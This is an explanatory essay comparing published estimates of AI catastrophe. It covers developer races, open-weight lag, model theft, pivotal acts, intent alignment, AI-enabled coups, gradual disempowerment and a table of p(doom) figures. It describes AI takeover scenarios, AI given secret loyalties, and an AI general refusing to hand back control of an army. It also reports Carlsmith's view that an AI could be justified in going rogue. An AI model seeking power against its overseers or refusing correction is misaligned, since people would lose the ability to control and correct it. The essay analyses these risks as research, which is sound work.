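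Karnofsky compared AI development to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could kill all the runners. Each developer wants to stay ahead of less careful ones, but anyone who moves too fast could cause a disaster. He thought the situation would be nerve-wracking even if safety took only about 10% more effort, because so many developers might decide not to make that effort.

Safety measures can also make an AI slower or less capable each time a developer uses it. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that has to run 1,000 times more slowly to be safe. An answer that would have taken one minute would then take almost 17 hours. A lab might truthfully say it had built a safe superintelligence, but the system would be of little use against a rival's AI running at full speed.

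Carlsmith finds some hope in the fact that hardly anyone wants to lose control of their AI. A reckless developer might become more careful if others gave it better evidence of the danger or shared methods that made safety easier to achieve. The main exceptions are people who want to build the most powerful AI they can and don't care what it values. Even they might find it hard to keep the race reckless for long, because an AI that wanted its successors to share its values would have its own reason to be cautious.

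How far such persuasion could go depends partly on why developers are racing. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky strongly rejected the common view that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would all like to slow down but feel forced to keep up with each other. If some developers would race even without pressure from rivals, a promise that everyone else will slow down won't be enough to stop them.

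### How closely rivals follow

The time the leading lab can spend on safety depends on how far ahead it is. The easiest gap to measure is the one between closed models, which people can use only through the company that runs them, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index of capability. The difference in scores was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks models can complete.

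The gap can be smaller for the best open-weight model on a particular day. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match scores closed models had already reached. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Other measures give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the cyber capabilities closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of test questions. Open models were about four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. This may be because some developers had trained their models on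 the public questions, deliberately or not.

These comparisons suggest that a leader can't count on having years to make its AI safe before others match it. However, they don't measure safety, and they cover only released models, so they don't show how far ahead a lab's internal systems might be. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky similarly expected that within two years of the first developer being able to destroy the world, five more would be able to. Recent gaps are much shorter than two years, and once a developer has published a model's weights, far more than five people may be able to modify it.

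A short lag could still leave the leader with a large advantage if progress speeds up. According to Mozilla, the length of tasks that closed models can do doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lag means the leader's AI can do tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. If the doubling time fell to one month, it could do tasks about 21 times as long with the same lag. The leader might then be strong enough to contain its rivals even with a lead of a few months, but it would also have to keep its own AI safe while that AI was changing much faster.

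### Stolen models

A rival could catch up with the leading lab by stealing its work. In his November 2026 interview with Patel, Christiano said that the leading labs' security wasn't strong enough. If a lab built a very powerful AI and delayed deploying it for safety reasons, he saw a good chance that the AI, or the methods for building it, would leak or be stolen. In his summary, Patel names China as the likely thief and warns that the labs might then be unable to slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

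Constantin reports that Christiano based this partly on recent break-ins. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, reaching either the workplace messaging service Slack or OpenAI's shared code, and had enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. He thought fixing the problem would take months at least, and possibly six to twelve. Until then, he wanted the labs to stop improving their training algorithms, though he admitted that few people shared this view.

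Someone who steals a finished model also gets whatever alignment its developer has achieved, at least until they retrain it. But stealing an unfinished model, or only the methods for making AI more capable, may give them the capabilities without the safety work.

The risk of theft can cancel out the benefit of a delay. Suppose a lab could raise the chance that its AI is safe from 70% to 90% by waiting six months, and that theft is a danger only if it waits. During the wait, there is a 40% chance that someone steals the work and uses it carelessly, which would have a 50% chance of causing a loss of control. If these risks are independent of the lab's own success, the overall chance of success after waiting is 0.9 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5), or 72%. Waiting raises the lab's chance of success by 20 percentage points but the overall chance by only 2. If the risk of theft were 5%, the overall chance after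 waiting would be about 88%.

One can therefore accept Christiano's warning and still believe that the leading labs could align their AI if they had more time. The warning also gives those labs a reason to improve security before they need that time, because someone else may already have a copy of a lab's AI by the time it looks dangerous.

### Whether safe AI can stop unsafe AI

Much of the disagreement about overall success is about d, the chance that the leading lab's safe AI can protect people from other developers' unsafe AI.

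Yudkowsky thinks ordinary protection won't be enough. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that the first developers must use their AI to stop anyone else from destroying the world, which he calls a "pivotal act". His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it to show roughly how much power such an act would require. He also thinks that no AI weak enough to be harmless could perform a pivotal act. He gives the example of a sponge, which is safe but wouldn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

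He also thinks it would not be enough for all the powerful developers to hold back. As computers and algorithms improved, weaker groups would be able to build dangerous AI too. Restraint would give researchers more time, but the deadline would disappear only if progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere.

The five-developer example shows why growth in the number of developers matters. If the leader's AI has an independent 50% chance of neutralizing each failure, each of the other developers has only a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The overall chance of success is then 73% with four other developers (0.9 × 0.95⁴), but 7% with 49. A pivotal act after the first five developers would keep it at about 73%, if the act itself went well.

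The chance of success is higher if defenses improve. Suppose the first four rivals each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, but by the time the next 45 arrive, defenses are so strong that each has only a 0.1% chance. The overall chance of success is then about 70%, without anyone having to stop the latecomers from building AI. Yudkowsky's argument holds only if defenses don't improve this way or improve too late.

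Critics of pivotal acts argue that planning one is dangerous in itself. A company that intends to shut down its rivals by force gives them a reason to race or to attack first. Its own employees may stop trusting each other, and once they have a powerful AI, they may feel pressure to use it hastily before a competitor can react.

The first developer may also be unable or unwilling to carry out such an act. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that the first AI systems with human-level general ability will probably follow the orders of the people in charge. If AI improves fairly slowly, those systems won't be able to do anything like build tiny robots that melt every GPU, and would have to use more conventional methods, such as breaking into computers to sabotage other projects. A leader that succeeded at alignment would then face a difficult political decision, and might do nothing.

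In Karnofsky's minefield comparison, the aim is for many careful developers and governments together to be strong enough at any given time to contain the careless ones. They could stop others from deploying dangerous AI or limit the harm it does. Safe AI could help by finding and fixing security holes before a rogue AI uses them, by monitoring dangerous projects and by doing more safety research. If safe AI were already in wide use, a rogue AI of similar ability would also find it harder to make money or gain allies.

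This requires careful developers to deploy their AI quickly once they have good reason to think it is safe. If they give up on AI, careless developers will probably have the strongest systems. But if careful developers wrongly judge their own AI to be safe, they cause the catastrophe themselves, and Karnofsky warned that people would find it easy to believe their own system was safer than everyone else's. He also thought governments might have to take drastic action to stop dangerous projects, perhaps with very limited information.

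Christiano has worked with what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which supports a hopeful answer. The name comes from a proof that in certain games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. For AI, the assumption is that if an unaligned AI could use some strategy to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an equivalent one. If people with aligned AI start with 80% of the world's resources, they should end up with roughly 80% of the influence.

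An unaligned AI would still get the other 20%, but Carlsmith doesn't count rogue control of a fraction of civilization as a full loss of control. Under this assumption, the outcome depends on the safe developers' share of power rather than their number. One unsafe developer in five could be a minor problem if it is small, or a disaster if it already controls most of the world's computing power.

Christiano offered strategy-stealing as an assumption for use in arguments and as something that research might help make true. It could fail in several ways:

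- **Safe AI might be less effective.** Suppose safe developers start with 80 units of resources and double them every 18 months, while a rogue AI starts with 20 and doubles them every year. After six years, each side has 1,280. A lasting alignment tax can therefore wipe out a large initial advantage.
- **People might care less about the distant future.** An AI with long-term goals might invest everything in gaining influence while people spend part of their resources on living well. Christiano thought this might give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic situation.
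- **People might choose badly.** Some might hand over their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Others might not bother with alignment even when a solution is available.
- **People might not understand the best strategies.** A commenter saw a conflict between an AI that respects its user's wishes, including the mistaken ones, and an AI that competes as effectively as possible. Christiano replied that he meant the wishes people would have on reflection, which could include wanting the AI to gather resources on their behalf in ways they couldn't have thought of.
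- **People are easier to hurt.** They need food and breathable air, so an AI that doesn't could make threats that people can't make in return.

This contest matters less on Hubinger's view, because he thinks aligned and unaligned systems are unlikely to exist at the same time. But Yudkowsky sees the later and less careful developers as a central part of the danger. They disagree about what will happen, so stating the scope of their estimates more clearly wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

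### Scope in published estimates

Estimates of takeover risk are usually the broadest, because they count a takeover by anyone's AI. Christiano's November 2026 figures do this. Statements about progress in alignment are often much narrower. Leike's evidence that alignment looked increasingly solvable came mainly from Anthropic's own models, and Hubinger's statement that there was no plan yet for superintelligence was also about Anthropic. Good results at one company can't rule out a high risk of takeover, since a different company's AI might take over. Similarly, another company may still find a plan if one company lacks one.

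Karnofsky's estimate in the interview with Wiblin also covers every developer. He gave roughly even odds of things going well even if humanity continued to handle AI recklessly. A developer could hold the same beliefs and still claim a 90% chance of making its own AI safe. If seven independent developers each had that chance, and one failure was enough for disaster, the chance of success everywhere would be 48%. "Things going well" may also require more than avoiding a loss of control, which would make the two estimates even easier to reconcile.

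How much time developers have depends on politics as well as technical progress. Ryan Greenblatt's "Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk" (2025) sorts plans by the political will they need. His 7% risk estimate, mentioned earlier, assumes international coordination, so careful developers can worry less about careless ones overtaking them. Without that coordination, a careful company may have only as much time as its lead gives it, which could be a few months.

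The 7% is therefore an estimate for the best case, not of the overall risk. If there is a 20% chance of such coordination, and the risk is 40% without it, the overall risk is about 33%. Someone who accepted Greenblatt's 7% for the best case could still think the overall risk was far higher because they didn't expect governments to cooperate.

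## AI that does what it is asked and a good future

Even if every developer builds AI that faithfully serves its owner, the future could go badly, because some owners may want terrible things, and owners with reasonable aims may still leave each other much worse off. The chance that AI does what people ask can therefore be much higher than the chance of a good future. It can also be lower, since an AI that disobeys won't always do harm.

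### What intent alignment leaves out

In 2018, Christiano proposed calling an AI intent-aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he contrasted this with an AI that wants the world to contain many paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants to flourish.

The definition is about an AI's motives, not its ability. If an assistant buys you apples because she believes you like them, she is aligned with you even if you prefer oranges. Better information would make her more useful to you but no more aligned. An aligned AI can misread an instruction, overlook a side effect or make a moral mistake. It would try to judge which decisions are important enough to ask you about.

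An intent-aligned AI doesn't need to share its operator's values either. It might work for a person the way an employee works for a wage, because both sides gain from the deal. Such an AI is trying to do what the person wants for as long as the deal suits it. Complete alignment would require it to want the same things for their own sake.

Christiano called his definition extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for an AI, and we can't infer the answer from how it was trained. Evolution, for example, selected humans for leaving descendants, yet few people try to have as many as possible.

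The researcher Wei Dai objected that the narrow definition makes other urgent problems look secondary, such as helping people understand their own values. Dai worried that well-meaning AI could corrupt those values by giving people so much power so quickly that their moral judgment couldn't keep up, or by producing persuasive but wrong moral arguments on request. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that a well-motivated AI should easily realize that it should help people understand their values, and avoid drastic, irreversible actions until they do. Dai agreed that realizing this was easy but thought that helping was much harder. Someone who uses "alignment" in Dai's broader sense will probably give it a lower chance of success than someone who uses Christiano's, even if they both expect the same future.

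### Who has gone rogue

Under Carlsmith's definition, an AI has gone rogue if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. His examples settle most of the hard cases, and the table shows how his definition applies to the rest.

| Case | Is the AI trying to do what its user wants? | Has it gone rogue? | Is the result good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI general conquers a neighboring country on a dictator's orders | Yes | No | No |
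| A well-meaning AI makes a disastrous mistake | Yes | No | No |
| People freely let obedient AI run their companies, courts and armies | Yes | No | It could be either |
| An AI general refuses to invade and won't give the army back | No | Yes, unless its designers intended this | Possibly |

The dictator's AI general has not gone rogue, because the dictator intended the conquest. It would go rogue if it ignored his instructions or refused to return control of the army when he asked.

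An honest mistake isn't an attempt to gain power, so it doesn't count as going rogue. But one kind of mistake can lead to a takeover. Suppose an AI tells its owner that it can build a successor that would beat every competitor but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. If the owner tells it to go ahead, the AI has been honest and obedient, but there is still a 10% chance that the successor is misaligned. Intent alignment in one generation of AI therefore doesn't guarantee that people stay in control.

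People might hand over power because AI does a job better, or because they come to believe that AI systems deserve freedom and a say in politics. Carlsmith counts the transfer as voluntary only if nobody manipulated or coerced them. He thinks discussions of alignment have often confused the problem of preventing AI from seeking power in unintended ways with the problem of making sure the outcome is good when AI holds power legitimately. The two problems are connected because an AI that already runs the police and the army could much more easily go rogue later.

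Whether the disobedient general has gone rogue depends on what its designers intended. If they trained it to refuse to take part in wars of aggression and to keep the army out of the dictator's hands, it has done what they intended. If they didn't, it has gone rogue, even if it saved a country. Carlsmith accepts that an AI could be morally justified in going rogue. He also thinks a future shaped by a rogue "super-Claude" could be better than one shaped by a human dictator.

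Sometimes nobody knows what the designers intended. Carlsmith imagines a company whose written rules imply that its AI should lie about its own safety to a suspected terrorist, although the people who wrote the rules never thought of this. He suggests asking whether they would have clearly rejected the behavior after a little reflection. They would certainly reject killing all humans, but the answer for the lie remains unclear. He expects most unclear cases to matter less, though he says some could matter enormously.

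An estimate of intent alignment also has to specify whose intentions count. An AI that refuses to tell a customer how to build a bomb may be doing what its developer wants but not what the customer wants.

### How the two events overlap

Suppose someone gives intent alignment an 85% chance. They think a good future is 60% likely if it succeeds and 10% likely if it doesn't. Their overall chance of a good future is

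0.85 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 52.5%

Out of 1,000 possible futures, they would expect:

| | Good future | Not a good future |
|---|---|---|
| AI is intent-aligned | 510 | 340 |
| AI is not intent-aligned | 15 | 135 |

Intent alignment and a good future can each occur without the other. In 340 futures, AI tries to do what people want but the future isn't good. In 15, the future is good without intent alignment, perhaps because people catch the problem in time or because an AI disobeys an owner who would have done something worse.

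On these numbers, 340 of the 475 futures that aren't good, or 72%, have intent-aligned AI. If researchers made intent alignment certain, the chance of a good future would rise only from 52.5% to 60%. If better institutions instead raised the chance of a good future with intent-aligned AI from 60% to 80%, the overall chance would reach 69.5%.

If a pessimist gave intent alignment only a 20% chance and kept the other estimates the same, the chance of a good future would be 20%. Making alignment certain would raise that to 60%, while the better institutions would raise it only to 24%. Two people who agree about what happens after alignment succeeds can therefore still disagree about which problem to work on first.

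The 60% is invented, but several writers have given reasons to think the true number is well below 100%.

### Obedient AI in many hands

Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is about a world in which many people own obedient AI. Herd expects early systems to follow orders, partly because the people running AI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's combined. He also thinks an AI that follows instructions is probably easier to build than one with good values, and that mistakes in it are easier to correct.

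If nobody stops others from building such systems, more and more owners will have AI that can improve itself. One of them could order an AI to hide, build self-replicating factories underground or far from Earth, and keep improving until it can defeat everyone else. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round, in which whoever attacks first probably wins. Even an owner who doesn't want to attack may fear that someone else will.

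Even if every AI obeys its owner perfectly, the risk of an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. If each owner has an independent 0.5% chance of attacking in any year, the chance of at least one attack within ten years is 22% with five owners and 92% with 50.

Herd claims that the first developer would find it hard to stop everyone else, and also that the first attacker would win. One reader saw a contradiction, since a winning attack would stop everyone else. A possible answer is that such an attack might work but kill so many people that a responsible owner would keep putting it off, leaving the least responsible owner to launch it. Another reader doubted that attack beats defense in most areas, but thought it might in biotechnology.

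A third objection was that every owner would have superhuman advice. If fighting would be a disaster for everyone and a cooperative arrangement existed, the AI systems could tell their owners so. This would help if owners were about to fight because they had misjudged the situation, but less if each understood the danger and couldn't trust the others.

Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging precedent, as Herd acknowledged, but only nine countries have them. A reader replied that more participants might strengthen deterrence, because an aggressor would face more opponents. That depends on the victims being able to strike back, and in Herd's scenario the attacker stays hidden until they no longer can.

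After the discussion, Herd still thought none of the proposed solutions would work. He believed humanity could survive for a while, but not indefinitely, if a few governments each controlled a superintelligence. He hoped the first people to consult a superhuman AI would see the danger, agree to stop others from building more, and share the benefits widely enough to make the restriction acceptable.

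### Obedient AI in few hands

Obedient AI could also be dangerous if only a few people control it. Seizing a country by force has so far required help from many people, who can stop it by refusing to shoot or leaking the plan. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson and two colleagues argued that AI could remove this protection by doing those people's work. They described three dangers. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI that is loyal to one person. Someone who helps build an AI could give it a secret loyalty that survives when governments and armies adopt it. And a small group could keep the most powerful systems, and those systems' skill at strategy, cyberattacks and weapons design, to itself.

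None of this requires an AI to go rogue. Secret loyalty is the hardest case to classify, because one of the AI's designers intended it while the rest of the company and all its customers would have opposed it. An estimate of the probability of "AI takeover" that excludes human coups could be very low even if its author thought a dictatorship was likely.

Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, and that no single person should control the strongest systems. The first measure intentionally makes an AI less obedient to the people giving it orders. It also depends on developers wanting the AI to refuse even when the order comes from them.

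Giving more groups access to the strongest AI systems could make a coup less likely, but it could also raise the risk Herd describes, of a war between AI owners. Someone worried about both will probably want several groups to share control of a small number of systems.

### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a way people could lose control without a coup, a war or an AI rebellion. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because these systems can't run without people. People can influence these systems deliberately, through voting, boycotts and strikes, but they also have influence simply because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.

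In the United States, wages and other payments for labor have made up around 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their main source of income and much of their influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that let AI make decisions would tend to outcompete those that kept humans in charge, and could use their profits to lobby for laws and shape public opinion in their favor.

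Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but have little say over how the economy develops. For example, if human incomes grew fivefold while the economy grew 500-fold, people's share of the economy would fall to a hundredth of what it is now. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to get basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe and think it could plausibly lead to extinction.

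*Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not enough to keep people in control. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and divides the problem into two phases. People first have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, and then they have to keep control of a world in which AI is better than them at nearly everything. He points out that they could fail in the second phase even if no AI ever disobeyed, misunderstood an instruction or conspired with another AI.

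Carlsmith wouldn't count a free handover like this as a loss of control. Someone could consistently give loss of control a 5% chance and existential catastrophe a 50% chance if they thought most of the risk of catastrophe came from gradual disempowerment. Christiano's 2023 estimates had a smaller gap of the same kind, with 22% for takeover and 46% for irreversible damage.

An estimate can also miss this risk if its time window is too short. Mowshowitz quotes Dalrymple as expecting an irreversible loss of control in perhaps one to five years, but human extinction only in 10 to 20. The estimated probability of extinction within ten years could therefore be low even if the person estimating it thought humanity would by then have lost its last chance to prevent extinction.

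The economist Tyler Cowen responded to the paper by asking, in effect, why people would lose control of AI systems they own. Mowshowitz replied that many owners would let their AI act on its own because that would be more efficient, and that owners who insisted on being involved would fall behind.

Another critic argued in more detail that if AI reliably serves individual people, they can ask it where a new arrangement will lead, and shareholders, officials and voters will reject arrangements that would leave them powerless. This wouldn't take much cooperation, since each person's wish to keep their own power might be enough. The critic also argued that people can let AI make decisions without losing power, as long as they ultimately decide how to spend the proceeds.

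Defenders of the paper answered with a simple model. Two teams, each with humans and AI, compete, and only the more powerful one survives the week. One team asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other asks for the same but requires that its humans stay in charge. The first team should win because it has more options, but its humans may no longer be in charge.

The model shows how competition could push people out, but it assumes that keeping humans in charge puts a team at a decisive disadvantage. If human control made a team only 1% weaker, a slightly richer team could make up the difference, and a law that applied to both teams could remove the disadvantage. The critic's reply is also limited, because the people most able to protect themselves are those who already own companies or hold office. If only they succeed, most people will have lost control to a small group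 of humans rather than to AI.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out the public's response. In these scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In practice, people who expected to lose their jobs or influence would organize, and governments might change course. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they think AI would make it harder for people to coordinate. Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives, and he doesn't claim that resistance would make the future safe. His argument is a reason to doubt a smooth decline, but we can't infer from it how much to lower the probability of a bad future.

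### Surviving and flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) that even if humanity avoids all these dangers, the future would probably fall far short of what it could have been. He separates *surviving*, which means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, from *flourishing*, which is how good the future is if people survive.

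To illustrate, he supposes an 80% chance of survival and a future that is 10% as good as the best one people could feasibly achieve. These numbers are close to his own views. If a future without survival is worth about nothing, the expected value is 0.8 × 10%, or 8% of the best feasible future. MacAskill then compares two improvements:

- Making survival certain raises the expected value from 8% to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points.
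- Making the future as good as possible if people survive raises it from 8% to 80%, a gain of 72 points.

The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% of the best would add as much as removing all risk to survival, since 0.8 × 12.5% equals 1 × 10%.

If S is the chance of survival and F is the value of the future given survival, the ratio between the two gains is

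S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F)

With a 95% chance of survival and a future worth 5% of the best, the ratio is 361. But if someone keeps the 80% chance of survival and thinks a peaceful and prosperous world would achieve 90% of what is possible, the ratio falls to 0.44, so making survival certain would be worth more than twice as much as perfecting the future. MacAskill's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his view that the best futures would be vastly better than what most people would call a utopia. Later essays in the series defend that view.

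The ratio also compares the value of completely solving each problem, which nobody can do. On MacAskill's numbers, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.1 points of expected value, and raising the quality of surviving futures by one point adds 0.8. Work on survival would still be the better choice if a point of survival were more than eight times easier to gain than a point of quality. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his position, since it is unclear how much anyone can do now to improve the distant future. He claims only that the two kinds of work are about equally important.

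His ideas for improving the future include preventing a small group from seizing power and making AI "not merely corrigible but also loaded with good, reflective values". A corrigible AI lets people correct it. Corrigibility might be enough for survival, but the future would then depend on the people doing the correcting.

MacAskill wants people to aim for a state he calls viatopia instead of choosing a perfect society now. In viatopia, the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can thrive and people make major decisions carefully. By this standard, a world could be on a good path while still far from the best possible future.

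Someone with MacAskill's illustrative beliefs could say that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and that it will probably achieve less than a tenth of what it could. Most people would call the first statement optimistic and the second pessimistic.

### What researchers say about each event

Some researchers have estimated these events separately. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Both asked for the chance that the future would end up "drastically less" valuable than it might have been because:

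- people did too little technical research on AI safety (median answer 20%, mean about 30%);
- AI systems didn't do what their deployers wanted or intended (median 30%, mean about 40%).

Bensinger published the individual answers without names. Of the 43 people who gave single numbers, 29 gave a higher probability for AI not doing what its deployers intended, nine gave the same probability for both questions and five gave a lower one. The respondent with the largest gap, who answered 20% and 90%, thought technical research was necessary but that avoiding disaster would take much more. Another, who answered 26% and 66%, said researchers might solve alignment, but the builders of advanced AI might then apply the solution badly or ignore it.

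One respondent distinguished between AI that obeys its deployers and AI that is good for the future. They answered 56% to the question about deployers' intentions when they read it as asking about AI doing things that are bad for the future, but 38% when they read it literally. They wrote that deployers might want things that are bad for the world, in which case the future could benefit from AI that didn't do what its deployers wanted.

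The 70% left over from the 30% median therefore includes futures that people ruin with AI that does exactly what they intended.

The phrase "drastically less" was also ambiguous. One respondent pointed out that it could describe either a destroyed world or a wonderful one that could have been far better. They compromised between the two readings and answered 20% to both questions. By MacAskill's numbers, even the average surviving future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, so respondents who shared his view could have given very high answers without expecting a disaster.

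The survey is old, and only about 38% of those invited replied. Many respondents also said their estimates were unstable. The survey is better evidence that researchers distinguish between these events than of how likely the events are now.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. A 2025 reviewer of the book put the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%. The reviewer multiplied the probabilities of five steps, estimating each on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened.

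| Step | Chance | Futures left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligent agents | 90% | 900 |
| Training with roughly today's methods fails to align them | 30% | 270 |
| More sophisticated methods fail too | 30% | 81 |
| People don't shut the AI down after a near miss | 40% | 32 |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 26 |

Alignment fails in 81 of these futures, and disaster follows in 26 of those 81. The chance of avoiding this disaster is 97.4%, but the chance that alignment succeeds if someone builds superintelligent agents is 91% (819 out of 900).

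The reviewer separately estimated a chance of about 8% that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future, which is about three times the estimate for misaligned AI. If the two estimates cover the same period, the total chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI is about 10.6%, and misalignment accounts for only a quarter of it. The reviewer added that neither number includes most of the value humanity could lose, because that loss would occur in futures where people survive but do much less well than they could have.

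## Published estimates put side by side

One person's beliefs can produce almost the whole range of published numbers, depending on the outcome, scope, time window and condition used. A hypothetical forecaster, Nadia, considers 100 equally likely futures and sorts them by what has happened by 2050.

| Situation in 2050 | Futures out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nobody has built superintelligence | 15 |
| The leading lab's AI has taken control | 10 |
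| The leading lab's AI is obedient, but another developer's AI has taken control | 15 |
| Superintelligence exists and is safe only because people restrict its use | 20 |
| Every developer's superintelligence is obedient and usable | 40 |

AI takes control in 25 of these futures. Nadia thinks everyone dies in 10 of the 25 and in none of the other 75. She expects 22 of those 75 to go badly because of human choices, such as a war or a lasting dictatorship. She expects complete alignment in 5 of the 40 futures in the last row.

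If someone asked Nadia for the chance of "success", she could truthfully give any of seven answers.

| Question behind the answer | Futures that count | "Success" |
|---|---|---|
| Will any humans be alive? | 100 − 10 | 90% |
| Will people avoid an AI takeover? | 100 − 25 | 75% |
| If someone builds superintelligence, will the leading lab's be obedient and usable? | 15 + 40, out of 85 | 65% |
| Will the future go well? | 75 − 22 | 53% |
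| If someone builds superintelligence, will every developer's be obedient and usable? | 40, out of 85 | 47% |
| Will superintelligence exist, with every developer's obedient and usable? | 40 | 40% |
| Will anyone achieve complete alignment? | 5 | 5% |

The 40% and the 47% are based on the same 40 futures. The 47% is higher only because it excludes the 15 futures in which nobody builds superintelligence, which makes it 40 out of 85 instead of 40 out of 100. The 53% depends on the assumption that no takeover turns out well, which some people would dispute.

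Nadia's chance of a *bad* future also happens to be 47%, the sum of the 25 takeovers and the 22 failures through human choices. One newspaper could report 47% as her p(doom) and another as her chance that alignment succeeds everywhere, and both would be quoting her accurately.

Other people's answers may fall in a different order. If Nadia expected human choices to ruin only 5 of the 75 futures without a takeover, she would put the chance of a good future at 70%, above her 65% for the leading lab. So we can't rank the seven questions from easy to hard and use the ranking to convert one person's number into another's.

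### What real estimates leave open

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving estimated a chance of about 50% that "we all die" because of the development of smarter-than-human AI. Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute before moving to Resolution, a nonprofit that studies alignment. He wrote that people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, though the deaths could come after that period.

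Irving also worded the outcome in two ways. A few lines after giving the 50% figure, he described it as the odds of "being killed by superintelligent AI". If people wiped each other out in a war with AI-designed weapons, they would have died because of the development of AI, but no AI would have decided to kill them. Irving said he wasn't claiming precision. The number mainly reflects his view that several of the most basic debates about AI will stay unresolved until it is too late to change course.

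Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told a summit in October 2026 that there was a one in three chance of AI killing humanity within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*. He called this an intuitive judgment based on his experience and said the result "depends on what we do next". In an essay for *The Guardian* five weeks earlier, he had also written "roughly one in three", but he was describing the chance of an AI takeover and gave no time period.

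Geoffrey Hinton's estimates vary more. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. They also quote him saying in an April 2024 Q&A that the risk "of the existential threat" was actually more than 50%. The writer Andrew Doyle reports that Hinton gave a 10–20% chance of extinction within 30 years.

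Bensinger and his co-authors, writing on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predict extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. They also say MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term.

The claim about methods excludes futures in which nobody builds superintelligence, while the claim about policy includes them. If the danger comes from superintelligence, extinction can be more than 90% likely without a policy response only if it is also more than 90% likely that someone builds superintelligence. The claim about methods is easy to misread as a forecast. Developers will probably have better methods by the time they can build superintelligence, and much of the dispute is about whether those will be good enough. The phrase "anything like"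 allows for some improvement in methods, but it is unclear how much.

David Krueger, who helped set up the UK institute where Irving later worked, attaches a similar condition to his estimate. Mattila writes in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger considers extinction "more likely than not" if governments worldwide don't change course.

Dario Amodei and Yann LeCun also appear in almost every list. Amodei gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a figure Axios set beside one of Hinton's estimates. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and is the best-known skeptic about these dangers. PauseAI lists him at less than 0.01%, with a note that he considers the danger less likely than an asteroid.

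None of these people limits their extinction estimate to one developer's AI. An AI that killed everyone would do so regardless of who built it, so the table lists the scope of these estimates as any developer's AI.

| Speaker | Estimate | Outcome | Scope | Window | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving, October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies because of AI | Any (implied) | **Open** | None stated |
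| Turner, October 2026 | One in three | AI kills humanity | Any (implied) | 10 years | None stated |
| Turner, September 2026 | Roughly one in three | AI takeover | Any (implied) | **Open** | None stated |
| Hinton, advice to governments | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | Any (implied) | 20 years | None stated |
| Hinton, April 2024 | More than 50% | **Open** ("existential threat") | **Open** | **Open** | **Open** |
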